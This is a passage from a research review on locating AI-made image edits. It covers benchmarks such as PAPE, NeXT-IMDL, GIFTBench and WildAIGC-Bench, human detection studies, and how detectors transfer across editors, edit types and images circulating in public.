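The researchers removed this advantage by keeping only the 14,511 pairs whose masks were nearly equal in area. The gap was again positive in 26 of 27 comparisons, but ObjectFormer's gap on COCO shrank from 16% to 10%. Among these pairs, its gap was 51% for edits covering less than 5% of the picture, 14% for those covering 5–20%, and about zero for larger ones. The 51% is based on few images, since only 4% of the matched pairs have such small edits.

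Neither control rules out that the editor leaves different traces in odd edits than in plausible ones. Image generators learn from many pictures of umbrellas but few of umbrellas made of water, so they may draw the water umbrellas less cleanly. A localizer could then find the odd edit by its flaws rather than its oddness. The researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate plausibility from every trace of the editor.

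### When the odd edit came out ordinary

Editing models don't always carry out an odd instruction. A model asked for an umbrella made of water might draw a shiny blue umbrella. Three experts therefore reviewed 500 of the English-language pairs and could see the intended oddity in 372 (74%). They also rated how well each mask fitted the visible edit, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.59 for plausible edits and 4.58 for odd ones, so better masks for the odd edits don't explain the gap.

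This review provides the best evidence that visible oddity makes an edit easier to locate. On the 372 pairs where the experts could see the oddity, all nine localizers did better on the odd edit. On the other 128 pairs, only SIDA-7B, ForgeryTalker and TruFor did. If the gap came from something incidental, such as the wording of the odd instructions, it should have appeared in both groups. ObjectFormer's gap was 36% in the first group and 25% over all 500 pairs, which suggests that the main results understate the effect of visible oddity.

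In the smaller group, the gaps were −23% for ObjectFormer, −40% for SparseViT and −43% for CAT-Net, though they should have been near zero if visible oddity were the only difference that mattered. With only 128 pairs, this may be chance, or the edits may differ in some other way. The review also doesn't settle whether drawing flaws matter, because an editor that ignores the odd request and draws an ordinary umbrella has an easier object to draw.

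### Strange photographs that nobody edited

A localizer that responds to oddity should also raise false alarms on real photographs of strange scenes. The researchers collected 500 such photographs from photography communities, excluding composites and AI-generated images. The scenes look impossible because of perspective or viewpoint, as when a distant tower seems to stand on someone's palm.

On average, ObjectFormer wrongly marked 12.0% of the pixels in these photographs, FMAE 11.5%, PSCC-Net 11.2% and SIDA-7B 0.4%. The other five detectors marked between 1% and 7%. IML-ViT and ForgeryTalker marked at least one pixel in every photograph, though counting a single pixel as a false alarm is a very strict test.

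A newsroom would find 12% troublesome, but the test didn't include ordinary photographs, and ObjectFormer might mark just as much of a picture of an empty street. The test therefore shows that these localizers raise false alarms on strange scenes, but it doesn't show that the strangeness causes them.

### A gap between two low scores

None of the nine localizers located either kind of edit well. The highest average IoU in any collection was FMAE's on ImageNet, at 0.273 for plausible edits and 0.288 for odd ones. Marking every picture as entirely edited would have scored higher over the full test set. The four editors regenerate the entire image, which most existing localizers can't handle, so PAPE mainly measures how plausibility affects localizers that are already failing.

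A localizer that detected the traces left by editing models might find plausible edits as easily as odd ones. SegFormer did well on LocateEdit-Bench after training on images from similar editors, but it wasn't among the nine localizers tested on PAPE. PAPE is only a test set, and the researchers didn't train any model to close the gap between plausible and odd edits.

All the edits in PAPE are replacements, which limits what it can show about misinformation. A forger may also remove a bystander, add a weapon or change the words on a placard. A clean removal leaves no object that could look odd, so localizers that depend on oddity might do worse on removals than on PAPE's plausible replacements.

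### Can people spot local edits?

Plausibility also affects people. In an online experiment in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026), 59 people judged whether photographs had been modified with AI. Each of 60 photographs had an unedited version and four edited versions, which replaced a small or large object with something plausible or odd. In one photograph, the dog became a cat or a toaster, or the bed became an ottoman or a surfboard. The plausible and odd edits covered the same area, and GPT-4o screened out badly drawn edits.

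Participants recognised 841 of 1,704 edited images, or 49%. An odd replacement roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. For example, if people caught 40% of plausible edits, they would catch about 59% of odd ones. The size of the edit had no clear effect on their answers after correction for multiple tests.

Webcam eye tracking showed that participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on the edited region when it was large and 16% when it was small. The edit's plausibility had no detectable effect on how long they looked at it. Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials, so most of their mistakes can't have come from overlooking it. The sample was small and webcam tracking is imprecise, but the participants' judgments don't depend on the tracking.

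People were also poor at recognising local edits in other studies, which didn't vary plausibility. The 153 participants in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* had a balanced accuracy of about 64% on spliced edits, catching 59% of those with large masks and 54% of those with small ones.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people who played an online quiz in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time overall, but less than half the time on inpainted photographs. Software had edited these photographs by describing an object and replacing it with a generated one that fitted the description, so the edits were designed to be plausible. The researchers didn't balance the difficulty of the different kinds of image, so the quiz can't show that inpainting is harder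 to spot than whole-image generation.

People, too, can mistake an unusual photograph for a fake. The three images that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter made a helicopter's rotor blades look still.

Seeing an edited image beside a real one doesn't necessarily help people spot the edit. *CannyEdit* (2025) tested its own editing method by showing 137 people such pairs and asking them to pick the edited image. The 96 general users were right 49% of the time and the 41 people with experience of AI images 42%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was not independent and included only successful edits. Participants picked out edits by other methods 76–89% of the time, so an average over many editing methods can hide large differences.

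Knowledge of the subject may not help either. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the apparent result in 52 published figures. These were photographs of tumours and western blots, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein is present. The 24 reviewers, all researchers with doctorates and more than five years' experience, caught 38.5% of the altered figures and accepted 61.5% of the originals. Their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A band that is too dark still looks normal, so these edits were plausible in the same sense as the placard. But each edit took 5–10 attempts on average, and the team discarded the failures.

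### Do the same edits fool people and detectors?

PAPE and Deng's experiment suggest that plausible edits are harder for both localizers and people. Other evidence shows that an edit can fool most people and still be easy for a detector. Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, had GPT-4o compare inpainted photographs with their originals. If GPT-4o mistook the edit for the authentic picture, or couldn't tell them apart, the researchers classed the edit as deceiving. They then tested 42 people and several detectors on 1,000 images, half of them unedited. This is the share of edits that each caught:

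| | Deceiving edits | Undeceiving edits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 74% |
| CAT-Net | 70% | 58% |
| MMFusion | 49% | 36% |
| TruFor | 35% | 22% |
| PSCC-Net | 30% | 29% |
| MMFusion, retrained | 89% | 92% |
| TruFor, retrained | 99% | 100% |

People caught less than half as many of the deceiving edits as of the undeceiving ones. The original detectors caught at least as many of the deceiving edits as of the undeceiving ones. After training on other images from the same dataset, TruFor caught nearly all edits of both kinds, with an IoU of 0.87 on deceiving edits and 0.89 on undeceiving ones. Its accuracy on the full test set, which includes authentic images, was 95%.

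On AUDITS, too, localizers did about equally well on edits that crowd workers found realistic and those they found unrealistic. But these studies sorted edits by how convincing the result looked, which is not quite the same as how plausible it was. A badly drawn cat on a bed is plausible but unconvincing, and most people would reject a toaster there even if it were perfectly drawn. PAPE instead varies what the new object is.

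One explanation fits all these results. People mostly judge whether a scene makes sense, while a detector trained on the editor that made the image can use traces that people don't notice. An unfamiliar editor leaves few traces that a localizer has learned to detect, so a strange or prominent object may have more influence on the localizer's output. If so, PAPE's gap should shrink after training on the four editors. Researchers could test this by training one localizer on plausible edits alone and another on a mixture, then comparing their gaps on new photographs.

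People and models can also have trouble with the same image generators but different subjects. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared 136 people with four general-purpose multimodal models on wholly generated images of the kind people submit as evidence in disputes, such as photos of damaged goods. People's errors were largely unrelated to the models'. For instance, people were least accurate on receipts (61%), the category on which Gemini 3 Flash did best (90%). Yet both people and models did best on images from Qwen-Image-Plus and worst on those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, of which people caught 49% and the models an average of 6%.

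## Does training on some editors help against others?

Localizers found little of PAPE's edits, whether plausible or odd. The obvious remedy is to train them on similar edits, which greatly raised scores on AutoSplice. However, DALL-E 2 made all the edits in that training and test data, while a forger can use any editor, including one released after the detector.

### Why traces differ between editors

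A detector trained on photographs edited by Stable Diffusion 1.5 learns some traces that come from that model's autoencoder, and other editors have different autoencoders. When Pandey tested for such traces with a nearly identical version of the right autoencoder, the test missed most images. Other editors may also use a different architecture for the network that generates the new content, as FLUX.1 Kontext does.

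It is hard to predict which editors will resemble each other. Detectors trained on BG-REAL detected new backgrounds from Kandinsky 2.2 far better than those from SDXL or FLUX.1, although the training data had no images from any of the three generators.

Whether the editor uses a mask also matters. *NeXT-IMDL* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 558,269 edits from 32 editors, some of which take a mask and some only text. FreqNet, a detector trained on object removals by mask-free editors, was 96–98% accurate on removals by three mask-free editors but 50–52% accurate on six of the seven editors that take a mask. Mask-free editors usually leave traces all over the picture, and FreqNet had probably learned to detect that pattern, whereas a masked edit may leave traces only in a small area.

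### Testing on familiar and held-out editors

In a same-editor test, the detector judges new edits from an editor in its training data. In a held-out test, the editor is absent from training. Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, because the held-out editor may be harder to detect even after training. A better measure keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data:

gap for editor B = score on B with B in training − score on B without it.

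The results in *NeXT-IMDL* allow this comparison for seven editors that remove objects. The researchers trained a localizer called MaskCLIP once on four of these editors and once on the other three. These are its IoUs:

| Editor | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPaint | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Inpaint Anything | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| ZONE | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| CLIPAway | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| FLUX inpainting | 0.36 | 0.06 |
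| RORem | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 inpainting | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The average falls from 0.37 to 0.14. All the training and test edits are removals, so a change of operation can't explain the drop.

Results on OpenSDI, a dataset made with FLUX.1 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, give some idea of how performance falls as editors differ more from the training model. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* reports that MaskCLIP, a localizer trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, had an F1 of 0.76 on that model, 0.63 on version 2.1, 0.50 on version 3, 0.35 on SDXL and 0.18 on FLUX.1. TruFor, trained on the same model, fell from 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.10 on FLUX.1. Architecture alone doesn't explain the order, since MaskCLIP scored lower on SDXL than on version 3, even though SDXL is built more like version 1.5. The test images also differ between models, so some of the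 decline may reflect how hard each model's edits are to locate.

### Held-out editors from 2025

Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ManipShield*, built a dataset called ManipBench from 22,000 photographs. It has over 455,000 edits in 12 categories, including changes to objects, backgrounds, expressions and handwriting. Edits from 21 open editors are available for training, and four newer editors appear only in the tests. The researchers' own detector, ManipShield, is a fine-tuned vision-language model. The table gives its accuracy and that of three other trained detectors, as well as GPT-4o without any training on the task:

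| Detector | Familiar editors | FLUX.1 Kontext | Nano Banana | GPT-Image | Seedream 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManipShield | 97–98% | 81% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| AIDE | 94–96% | 77% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| UnivFD | 92–94% | 76% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| ResNet-50 | 87–89% | 65% | 58% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 67–71% | 67% | 67% | 68% | 65% |

Every trained detector lost at least 14 percentage points of accuracy on each of the four held-out editors, and ResNet-50 scored below the untrained GPT-4o on three of them. The training data included several editors based on FLUX.1, but edits by FLUX.1 Kontext weren't much easier to detect than those by the other held-out editors. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detectors missed more edits or raised more false alarms.

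ManipShield's ability to locate edits declined less. Its IoU was 0.73–0.80 on familiar editors and 0.70–0.72 on held-out ones. But it only had to match the annotators' boxes, which enclosed the whole of each changed object. Learning which objects people tend to edit may be enough to draw a fairly good box, regardless of the traces the editor leaves.

Predicting the outline of an edit seems to transfer less well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptForge-350k*, made a dataset of 354,258 edits by Nano Banana, BAGEL, FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit. To make the masks, they aligned each original with its edited version, compared the two with the vision model DINOv3 and marked the areas whose features differed most. Volunteers judged 172 of 200 sample masks essentially perfect and found substantial errors in eight. The researchers' localizer, ICL-Net, had an IoU of 0.625 on the four familiar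 editors and 0.415 on unseen ones.

Scores varied widely even among editors included in the training data. FOCAL, another localizer trained on PromptForge-350k, had an F1 of 0.81 on FLUX.1 Kontext, 0.59 on Nano Banana and 0.55 on BAGEL. If BAGEL had been held out of training, the same score would have looked like a failure to generalize.

Success on commercial tools can also depend on which editors are in the training data. *NeXT-IMDL* tested localizers on removals made with Photoshop and the photo app Meitu. MaskCLIP had an IoU of 0.48 on Meitu and 0.18 on Photoshop when trained on edits from one set of academic editors, but only 0.08 and 0.14 when trained on edits from another set.

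### Operation, size and subject

A new editor is only one of the things that can change between training and use. If a localizer has learned from added placards, it may fail when someone removes a placard, even with the same editor. *NeXT-IMDL* has separate tests for this. Averaging MaskCLIP's IoU over the editors for each operation gives:

| Trained on | Tested on removals | Tested on replacements | Tested on additions |
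|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Replacements | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Additions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

A localizer trained on additions is nearly useless for removals, perhaps because it learned to find a new object and a removal leaves only background, such as wall or pavement. The researchers say that training on removals transfers best, so they call removals a "universal donor" and recommend using them early in training. A localizer trained on removals does lose little when tested on other operations. But training on replacements gave a higher score on additions than training on removals did (0.36 against 0.22), and a higher average over all the editors. Another localizer, Mesorch, learned almost nothing from removals, with an average IoU of 0.005.

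Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFTBench*, found a similar pattern. Their benchmark has 115,013 forgeries made from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions. Each forgery has labels on four axes:

- the source of the change (splicing, copy-move, conventional removal or AI editing);
- the target (an object, part of an object or the background);
- the operation (add, remove or replace);
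- the composition (a single edit, an edit with a regenerated boundary, or several edits together).

When trained on removals, the localizer SparseViT had an F1 of 0.79 on removals, 0.78 on additions and 0.73 on replacements. When trained on additions, it had an F1 of 0.89 on additions but 0.49 on removals. Mesorch again did badly after training on removals, with no F1 above 0.32, so the advantage of training on removals depends on the localizer.

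Training also transfers better between editors for additions than for removals. In the seven-editor comparison, MaskCLIP lost about 60% of its average IoU on removals when the editor was held out of training. On additions by three editors, it lost about 30%, from 0.68 to 0.48. PowerPaint was in both tests, and holding it out reduced MaskCLIP's IoU from 0.50 to 0.26 on removals but only from 0.79 to 0.71 on additions. A localizer can find an added object partly by recognising it as an object, so it depends less on the editor's traces.

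The size of the edit matters at least as much as the choice of editor. *NeXT-IMDL* sorts edits into three groups by area. After training on the largest edits, MaskCLIP had an IoU of 0.63 on large edits and 0.07 on small ones. After training on the smallest, it scored 0.28 on small edits and 0.01 on large ones. A localizer trained on edits the size of a placard might therefore miss a replaced background, and vice versa.

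Training and testing on different subjects had a smaller but substantial effect. After training on people, MaskCLIP scored 0.39 on edited people, 0.12 on animals and 0.11 on objects. Training on objects gave the most even results, with 0.36 on objects, 0.25 on animals and 0.22 on people.

These effects are hard to separate completely. In the operation tests, different editors made the removals, replacements and additions, so a change of operation usually also meant a change of editor. Dou and colleagues change one label at a time but don't match the others, and they found that background edits tend to be larger than object edits and have softer boundaries. A drop in performance that appears to come from the edit's target could therefore come from its size. They also never train a detector on some AI editors and test it on a different one, so GIFTBench can't directly measure transfer between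 editors.

### More editors in training

The simplest remedy is to train on more editors, and Xu and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They trained ResNet-50 and ManipShield on edits from one family of models at a time, then on all 21 open editors. This was their average accuracy on the four held-out editors:

| Training edits | ResNet-50 | ManipShield |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 family | 58.8% | 67.7% |
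| Stable Diffusion 1.5 family | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| SDXL family | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| FLUX.1 family | 63.0% | 73.9% |
| OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image-Edit | 63.5% | 76.6% |
| All 21 editors | 62.1% | 81.5% |

ResNet-50 did no better on held-out editors when trained on 21 editors than when trained on two recent ones. It also scored three to six percentage points lower on familiar editors than when trained on a single family. With the 21 editors, ManipShield scored about five points higher on held-out editors than its best result with one family, and it improved on familiar editors too. More editors therefore help only if the detector can learn something the editors share. For both detectors, training on newer families helped more than training on older ones, perhaps because the newer families more closely resemble the held-out editors.

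Recent training images have to be edits, not just recent. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, tested 17 detectors on wholly generated images and on objects removed or replaced by six editors, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. They then retrained most of the detectors on authentic images and images generated by Qwen-Image. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of them:

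| Detector | Generated images, before | Generated images, after | Edits, before | Edits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 56.0% | 92.8% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 91.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| UnivFD | 49.8% | 79.0% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DDA | 67.7% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| OmniAID | 63.8% | 73.6% | 63.9% | 52.4% |

After retraining, all five detectors improved on generated images, but DDA and OmniAID became worse at detecting edits. DDA may have become worse because retraining replaced fakes that Chen and colleagues had carefully matched to real photographs.

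Some of the original detectors, including ForgeLens, SAFE and NPR, did much better on GPT-Image 2's edits than on those of other editors. ForgeLens had a balanced accuracy of 93% on GPT-Image 2 but only 50–53% on the others. Since these detectors had learned from much older generators, they may have been reacting to some trace of how GPT-Image 2 processes or saves its pictures. DailyBench has no matched controls to test this.

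A detector can also catch more fakes by flagging more images overall, including authentic ones. The original version of Effort caught 69% to 97% of the generated images, depending on the generator, but also flagged about 60% of the authentic ones.

### The cost on older forgeries

Training on AI edits alone can make a localizer worse at finding conventional forgeries. In Dou and colleagues' tests, SparseViT trained only on AI edits had an F1 of 0.74 on AI edits, 0.49 on splices and 0.25 on copy-move forgeries. Trained only on splices, it scored 0.92 on splices and 0.60 on AI edits. When localizers failed on an unfamiliar kind of forgery, they mostly missed edited pixels and rarely marked authentic ones as edited.

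Mixing the two kinds of forgery reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. GIFTBench's training set includes both, and Dou and colleagues compared it with a standard mix of older datasets. These are the F1 scores on collections that neither training set includes:

| Test collection | TruFor, older mix | TruFor, GIFTBench | SparseViT, older mix | SparseViT, GIFTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
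| Columbia | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| NIST16 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| AutoSplice | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| CocoGlide | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| BR-Gen | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Both localizers improved greatly on the three collections of AI edits and got worse on the four older ones. Part of the loss on CASIA v1 is probably because the older training mix includes CASIA v2, which gave localizers trained on it an advantage there. A newsroom that also deals with Photoshop forgeries might do better to keep both versions of a localizer.

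PSCC-Net scored 0.856 on AutoSplice after training on GIFTBench, almost the same as the 0.862 it reached after fine-tuning on AutoSplice itself, though the two papers may have tested differently. Training on images from a varied set of other editors can apparently replace training on images from DALL-E 2, at least for large masked edits like those in AutoSplice.

### Training without masks

Another proposed remedy is to train the localizer without edit masks. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* trains its localizer, ReGFLoW, only on labels that mark whole images as real or fake. The paper argues that because a mask labels everything outside the edited region as authentic, a localizer trained on masks learns to ignore any traces the editor left there. It relies instead on clues such as object outlines, which may not help with other editors. In one example, a mask-trained localizer marked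 only an object-shaped part of a wholly generated image.

ReGFLoW's training has four steps:

1. The autoencoder of an early Stable Diffusion model copies the image. The difference between the image and its copy, r = |image − copy|, is often smaller or more regular for generated content.
2. A network combines r with other features of the image and gives each square of a 16 × 16 grid a score for how suspicious it is.
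3. A weighted average of these scores, in which the most suspicious squares count most, gives the whole image a score s.
4. For each pair of a fake and a real image, the loss is log(1 + exp(m − s_fake + s_real)), where m is the desired margin between their scores.

With m = 1, a fake that scores 2 and a real image that scores 1.5 give a loss of about 0.97. If the fake's score rises to 4, the loss falls to about 0.20. The network can raise that score only by finding squares that distinguish fakes from real images, so it learns to locate suspicious areas without receiving a mask.

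ReGFLoW outperformed every mask-trained localizer in tests on other datasets and in tests that mixed edited photographs with fully generated images. The paper describes its results on held-out editors in general as only "competitive". ReGFLoW's reliance on one autoencoder could also be a weakness, given how specific Pandey found autoencoder traces to be.

The method also changes what the localizer detects. Uluirmak and Kurban's ranking loss compares an edit with a matched control, but ReGFLoW's compares it with any real image, so the network can satisfy the loss by detecting traces of processing. If an editor regenerates the delegate's whole photograph to add a placard, ReGFLoW might mark every pixel, which would be little help to a fact checker.

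### Features from pretrained vision models

Detectors can also start from large vision models pretrained on huge collections of ordinary images. MaskCLIP combines CLIP with a masked autoencoder, a model that learned fine visual detail by filling in hidden parts of images. It was clearly the best of the six localizers in *NeXT-IMDL*, but much of its advantage was on familiar editors. Its pretrained features raised scores more than they reduced the drop on unfamiliar editors. On the seven removal editors, MaskCLIP's average IoU fell by 61% when the editor was held out of training, while TruFor's fell by about 68%, from 0.17 to 0.06.

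UnivFD uses CLIP's features without changing them. After training on removals by mask-free editors, it was about 71% accurate on such editors and 68% on editors that take a mask. FreqNet, with the same training, averaged 97% and 56%. UnivFD's features are less closely fitted to the training editors, so its accuracy varies less between the two kinds of editor but is much lower on the familiar kind.

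Dou and colleagues' localizer, ForenScope, uses DINOv2. After training on GIFTBench, it averaged an F1 of 0.67 on nine other datasets, compared with 0.63 for SparseViT. It outperformed SparseViT on NIST16, CocoGlide and BR-Gen, but scored only 0.55 on Columbia's simple splices, where SparseViT scored 0.81.

Even with DINOv2, the training data made a large difference. ForenScope trained only on CASIA v2 had an F1 of 0.19 on BR-Gen and 0.47 on CocoGlide. Training on GIFTBench raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.80. The F1 scores exclude authentic photographs, so they don't measure how often ForenScope would mark one as edited. In a separate test on eight outside collections that include authentic images, its image-level detector had an average AUROC of 0.935.

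## How well do these benchmarks match edited images that circulate in public?

Even when researchers tested detectors on editing tools the detectors had not been trained on, they usually chose the objects to change, ran the software and saved the files themselves. People who edit photographs to deceive may change other things, and other people have often cropped, compressed or screenshotted the images before they reach a detector. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated in public and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

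### Collecting documented cases

Language models regularly search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for candidates and draft a label for each. Human reviewers then look for evidence about each image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph, a generator's visible mark or a published investigation. A false story about an image isn't enough evidence, because a genuine photograph can carry the wrong date. The team used no detector to choose images, so the selection doesn't directly favour images that are easy or hard for one detector.

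The collection includes wholly generated scenes, edited photographs and AI-enhanced pictures. It also has some images that deceived nobody, such as a fashion campaign that the clothing company Mango openly made with AI. The overall scores therefore measure how well detectors recognise AI images in circulation, and misleading edits are only some of those images.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors. Ten were visual detectors, which give each image a score, and six were multimodal models already trained to recognise fakes. The other eight were general-purpose multimodal models, such as Gemini. The researchers asked these eight to label each image "real" or "fake", and told them to count AI editing and enhancement as fake, but not ordinary cropping or compression.

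### Lower scores than on other benchmarks

Average balanced accuracy was 58% for the visual detectors, 60% for the specialist multimodal models and 73% for the general-purpose ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 79.22%.

Yu and colleagues also ran the visual detectors on eight other benchmarks that contain both real and AI images:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, average of eight others | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | AI images caught | Photographs flagged | AUROC, WildAIGC-Bench |
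|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.566 |
| PE-336 | 92.3% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 8.6% | 0.521 |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% | 0.721 |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% | 0.747 |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% | 0.693 |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 0.463 |
| CO-SPY | 71.1% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 0.538 |
| AIDE | 69.8% | 54.5% | 21.3% | 12.4% | 0.599 |
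| DRCT | 69.0% | 57.8% | 29.7% | 14.1% | 0.660 |
| Effort | 58.9% | 53.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 0.574 |

All ten detectors did worse on WildAIGC-Bench than their own averages on other benchmarks, mainly because they missed more fakes. The share of AI images they caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points, while five of them flagged fewer genuine photographs as fake. The detector Effort had the smallest drop, but it was barely better than guessing on the other benchmarks.

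A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell for all ten detectors. Results at a single threshold can make a detector look merely cautious when it also ranks many fakes poorly. PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained themselves, caught 22.8% of the fakes and flagged only 1.7% of the photographs. The fakes it caught outscored nearly all the photographs, which accounts for about 0.23 of its AUROC of 0.566. The remaining 0.34 comes from the 77% of fakes it missed, so a missed fake outscored a random photograph only about 44% of the time (0.34 / 0.77).

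The missed fakes thus tended to score slightly lower than real photographs. Differences in processing could be one reason. The websites of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the American network ABC supplied 59% of the genuine photographs, while the AI images came from 162 sites. The benchmark has no matched controls to test this explanation.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to photographic realism, local edits and the damage that sharing does to images. Damage from sharing is unlikely to be the main cause, because three of the eight other benchmarks, SynthWildX, WildRF and ITW-SM, also contain images from social media, and B-Free's balanced accuracy on them was between 90% and 96%. ITW-SM took its AI images from accounts and communities that openly post them. People showing off a generator's abilities may choose more striking pictures than people trying to pass off a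 fake as a news photograph.

### When a model knows the event

General-purpose models can compare a picture with what they have learned about the world. Kimi K3 flagged an AI image of the Hollywood sign on fire. Its explanation was that the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and that the letters and flames were irregular. GPT-5.6 accepted the same image as real because the light and terrain looked right. Gemini flagged a picture of a flooded Disney World partly because the layout didn't match the real park.

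A model's written reason may not be what determined its answer, but knowledge of this kind could plausibly help with edits that leave few visible flaws. It could also inflate the scores, because fact checkers had already published articles about many of these images, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included some of them. A model checking an edit posted an hour after an event would have neither a fact check nor a record of what happened. However, the tests allowed little or no extended reasoning, so the same models might do better if allowed to reason longer.

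The groups made partly different mistakes. All ten visual detectors missed the same 94 of the 600 AI images, but Gemini caught 45 of these. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Still, 222 of the AI images were each accepted as real by at least 18 of the 24 detectors.

### Edits beside their originals

Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edits, which allowed a stricter test. A detector passed only if it labeled the original authentic and flagged the edit. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the detectors labeled both pictures authentic.

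According to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone submitted one of these edits, a photograph of a storefront, as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. The edit removed two parked vehicles that appear in the original. Neither LocateEdit-Bench nor PAPE includes removal edits. No detector classified both the original and the edited photograph correctly.

Gemini passed on eight of the 20 pairs, Kimi on seven, DDA, the best visual detector, on five, B-Free on four and PE-518 on none. Guessing at random would give five on average, though it would also flag half of the originals. If these edits were as easy to detect as the average AI image in the collection, Gemini should have passed on about 12 pairs (0.60 × 0.984 × 20) and B-Free on about seven. The edits were therefore probably harder to detect than the rest, although 20 pairs are too few to measure the difference well.

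Yu and colleagues also checked whether each visual detector scored the edit higher than its original. DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY each did so in 14 of the 20 pairs. Guessing would give 10 on average, and with ten detectors tested, a few could reach 14 by chance.

Someone added luxury-brand clothes and logos to a press photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 of the 24 detectors classified the result as real. AAP FactCheck exposed the edit by comparing it with the original. Another edit added a bus to an image of a real flyover in Mumbai so that it appeared stuck where the lanes narrow, and 20 detectors classified it as real.

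EDMO's list of fact checks for February 2026 includes one by the Slovak organisation Demagog about a photograph of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in Bratislava. Demagog found that the picture was digitally altered and that the Slovak politician Ivan Korčok does not appear in the original. DeceptionDecoded, which excludes captions with named people, has no fakes of this kind.

### When "enhancement" changes the facts

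Some people alter a photograph while trying to make it clearer. AI enhancement adds detail that resembles its training images, because it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. If a face is only 20 pixels wide, many different faces would fit those pixels. The software produces one of them, and a viewer might then identify the wrong person.

WildAIGC-Bench includes a picture that someone used AI to reconstruct from low-resolution footage. It shows clear facial features and clothing that couldn't be determined from the footage. The fact-checking site Lead Stories investigated the picture. Of the 24 detectors, 23 classified it as real.

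Enhancement is difficult to label because the same process can harmlessly sharpen the stone of the doorway and invent a misleading face elsewhere in the picture. Zhuang and colleagues' definition of edited pixels would cover the face, whose identity may have changed, but not the doorway. Yu and colleagues label the whole enhanced picture as fake, so a detector trained on such labels could learn to flag any photograph that AI software has sharpened.

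### Captions and watermarks as evidence

Many of the collected images were part of a social media post or a collage. For 126 AI images, Yu and colleagues tested both the file as they found it and a version cropped to the picture itself. The scores above use the cropped version where one exists.

Cropping these images raised the share that visual detectors caught by an average of 5 percentage points. These detectors usually shrink an image or take a fixed-size piece of it, so text and buttons may make up much of their input from a screenshot. But cropping lowered the average share that general-purpose models caught by 12.8 points. GPT-5.6 fell from 62% to 34%, and Gemini from 78% to 60%.

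To find out why, the researchers recorded what each crop had removed. The table gives the average change in the share of fakes caught, in percentage points:

| Removed by cropping | Images | General-purpose models | Specialist models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's mark or AI label | 25 | −23.0 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Text about the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +12.1 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | −6.9 | +5.8 |
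| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.3 | +8.0 |

General-purpose models lost little or no performance when the cropped margin contained neither watermarks nor text, so they had apparently been using those clues. GPT-5.6 flagged a picture of a train because of the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but treated the cropped picture as plausible news footage. When a caption in another post placed a cricket celebration at the 2026 final, GPT-5.6's response raised doubts about whether the players had appeared together there. Without the caption, it treated the same pictures as plausible.

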